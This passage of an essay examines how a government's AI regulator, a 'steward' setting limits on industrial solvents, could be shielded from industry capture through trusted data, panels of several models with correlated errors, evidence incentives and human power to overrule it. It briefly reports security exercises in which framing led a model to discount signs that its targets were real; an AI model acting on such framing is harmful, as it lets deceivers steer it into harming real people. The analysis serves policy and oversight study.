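Her most useful idea for an AI may be a first draft that no interested party has influenced. A small team inside the agency would write it from the law alone, and the agency would later have to explain any significant departure from it. Officials can't forget the lobbyists they have met, but a fresh copy of the steward could draft a limit without ever seeing the application. That would reduce the effect of framing, which in Anthropic's security exercises led a model to discount signs that its targets were real. The fresh copy would still have any assumptions that the steward absorbed in training.

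### A little data known to be sound

A government may be able to vouch for only a small part of the steward's data. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017) ask how much a system can learn when most of its data may be false. They assume that some share of the data is sound and assume nothing about the rest.

If less than half the data is sound, the false data may include convincing imitations of the sound data. Suppose 200 of 1,000 toxicity readings are sound and average 20, while the rest form four groups of 200 that average 10, 30, 40 and 50. Nothing in the data shows which group is real. Charikar and colleagues proved that a system can still produce a short list of answers that includes one close to the truth, provided that the sound data aren't too spread out. The system can then use a small trusted sample to pick the right answer. In this example, a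 few readings near 20 from an honest laboratory might be enough.

This makes scarce good data more useful, but it gives whoever supplies that data a great deal of power. A producer that controlled those few readings could choose any of the five answers, and 200 other readings would appear to confirm its choice.

Developers can also use trusted data to correct for errors in their other data. In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks on Labels Corrupted by Severe Noise*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) used a small trusted set to estimate how often each true label had been replaced by each false one, and then adjusted the training to account for this. If independent pathologists found that producers' scientists had called 30 per cent of damaged livers healthy, developers could make a similar correction. But the method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the liver's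 true condition, which would be false if a producer mislabelled livers only in studies of its most profitable solvent.

Both methods work on readings and labels, but it is much less clear how to apply them to an outlook spread through thousands of textbooks. Neither helps without trusted data on hearing.

If developers recorded where each document came from, including who funded a study, which laboratory ran it and which animals it used, they could count three reports on the same rats as one study. Investigators could also remove one supplier's work without guessing what else depended on it. Developers can easily keep these records while they collect the data, but can hardly reconstruct them from a finished model. The records can mislead when a producer funds research through a university. A strict rule requiring a known origin could also exclude evidence from a worker who leaks a plant's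 true emissions and can't safely be named.

### Several stewards

If one steward has a blind spot, a government might train others on different sources and let them vote. How much this helps depends on how often they make the same mistakes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a standard formula for the number of independent votes that *N* correlated votes are worth:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*),

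where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Eight votes with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand votes are worth no more than two.

Existing models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Errors were more similar among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Choosing more accurate stewards for a panel may therefore make it less diverse.

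A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A government that bought both models could wrongly believe it had two independent opinions.

Other recent tests had similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families, judging how pairs of sentences relate, were worth about 2.2 independent votes. More sophisticated ways of weighting their votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and an independent one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. The formula above gives three such models about 1.2 independent votes, compared with about 2.1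 for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

The results are mixed. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in committees of different kinds of model, errors overlapped little enough for voting to work. The models in most of these tests probably learned from much the same web text, so stewards with deliberately separate sources might do better. Nobody seems to have tried this with regulators. Giving copies of one model different instructions isn't a good substitute. *Model Capability Dominates* tested that idea on competition mathematics and rejected it.

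Comparing several models may be more useful for flagging doubtful answers than for settling them by majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. But at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so some model had the correct answer in about nine-tenths of the cases the majority got wrong. A government that sent disputed solvents to a laboratory would catch more errors than one that counted votes. It would also pay for many unnecessary tests, because at least one of 15 models will often disagree with a correct majority.

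Separate training has a drawback too, because the independent literature on solvents in this country is small and a steward that learned only from it would know less. Moss and Carpenter see a similar danger in splitting oversight of a complex industry among several human regulators, because the agencies may end up with less expertise and depend more on industry insiders.

### When immunity goes too far

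These safeguards all make the steward harder to influence, and Tai's model implies that a government could overdo this. In the model, an industry produces information partly to win over its regulator. If it couldn't do so, it would produce less information, and the public could be worse off. Tai concludes that lawmakers generally do best with a regulator who starts out more opposed to the industry than they are, but whom the industry can win over through activities that also produce good information.

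*Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012) shows that a party that has to reveal everything it finds has no reason to look for evidence, because on average the evidence will leave the decision-maker's belief unchanged.

Suppose the right limit for a plant is equally likely to be 30 or 70 kilograms a day, and only the producer can find out which. Without a study, the steward sets the limit at 50 and is always wrong by 20. With a study, the limit would be 30 or 70, which still averages 50, so the producer has no reason to pay for one. If the steward added 5 kilograms to the limit of any producer that ran a thorough study, the limit would be 35 or 75. The producer would gain 5 kilograms on average, and the steward would be wrong by only 5.

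The steward could do better still by setting a limit of 45 whenever a study is missing and the right limit when it has one. The producer would gain the same 5 kilograms on average, and the error would disappear. The steward would then resemble Tai's regulator who starts out opposed, but this works only if it can commit to a stricter limit than its own best estimate of 50.

Tai's objection is therefore strongest when only the producer can get the facts cheaply, the government can neither order the tests nor pay for them, and the steward can't credibly threaten to be strict. It is weaker for a yes-or-no licence, because a producer that needs to push the steward past a threshold already has a reason to commission a study, even if a blunt one. It doesn't justify tolerating false emissions reports or a slanted panel of graders, which influence the steward without giving it new facts about the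 solvent. The technical literature is a mixed case, because producers might publish less toxicology if it no longer helped them.

Tai illustrates the model with two SEC rulemakings, but two cases don't show how often the effect occurs. Xu and Suen also find that a party has less incentive to hide evidence when someone else can obtain independent information. So a government could stay open to producers' studies and still fund a laboratory to check them.

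### Who chooses the people to trust

Someone has to choose the trusted laboratory, the opposing advocate and the auditors, and a producer that influenced those choices wouldn't need to influence the steward directly. Paying auditors from a central pool helps only if producers don't run the pool. The median rule stops individual graders from gaining by exaggeration, but whoever picks the panel can still influence the result.

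Choosing at random doesn't solve this if the whole profession leans one way. If 80 per cent of the country's toxicologists work for producers, a random panel of five will have a producers' majority about 94 per cent of the time. Moss and Carpenter describe work by Luigi Zingales on whether special interests have captured academic economists, and conclude more broadly that an industry can capture an agency by capturing the profession that advises it.

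Someone could always question another person's honesty, so the regress has no logical end, but in practice it can end at a fact that many unconnected people can check. If a rival firm, a foreign university and the neighbours all measure the air outside the plant and get the same result, it matters much less who appointed whom. Judgments about what a swollen liver means are harder to check this way.

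The choice of who makes the appointment can also strengthen the chain. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argue that the White House office that reviews regulations from many agencies is hard to capture because it doesn't deal with a single issue. By the same logic, a general audit office that also covered banks and food would be better than a chemicals ministry at choosing the laboratory. But its staff would know less chemistry and might ask the producers' toxicologists for advice.

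Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare and conclude that existing defences must be at least partly effective. This is somewhat reassuring about the regress, but capture is so hard to prove that the small number of proven cases is weak evidence that capture is rare.

### When people correct the steward

A government that keeps the power to overrule or dissolve the steward has a last defence, but its ministers and legislators have to know when to use it. If they read the same studies as the steward and consult the same toxicologists, they will tend to approve its mistakes. By the formula for correlated votes, a steward and a legislature whose errors had a correlation of 0.9 would together count as 1.05 independent judgments.

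People with good intentions can be misled, just as a well-meaning steward can. *Manufacturing Doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2015) models a benevolent government that pursues the public's welfare as citizens perceive it. The citizens trust the industry's evidence more than they should, and the government acts on their beliefs. In such a country, producers could use the power of correction against a steward that was right, by persuading voters that its limit on the solvent was alarmist.

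The press can sometimes bring in information that regulators lack. Moss and Carpenter point to the US Superfund law of 1980 on toxic waste sites, which Congress passed over the chemical industry's vehement objections after national reporting on Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste. Journalists can supply such information most easily when the harm is visible and the victims live near each other. When the harm shows up only in statistics, journalists must rely on experts. Shapiro (2014), in *Special Interests and the Media*, models rival interests that invest in credentialed advocates to put their case to voters through the news.

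Legislators would need some facts from sources other than the steward and the producers to make human correction useful again. They could fund random retests of licensed solvents and regular hearing tests for workers, with the results sent directly to legislators. They could also compare the steward's limits with those in countries where other firms did the research.

They would need a few toxicologists of their own to interpret all this, on secure salaries and with no plans to join a producer. Most years these toxicologists would largely repeat the steward's work, so a government under pressure to save money would be tempted to let them go. Without them, it could still dissolve the steward, but it would have to ask the producers' toxicologists what should replace it.
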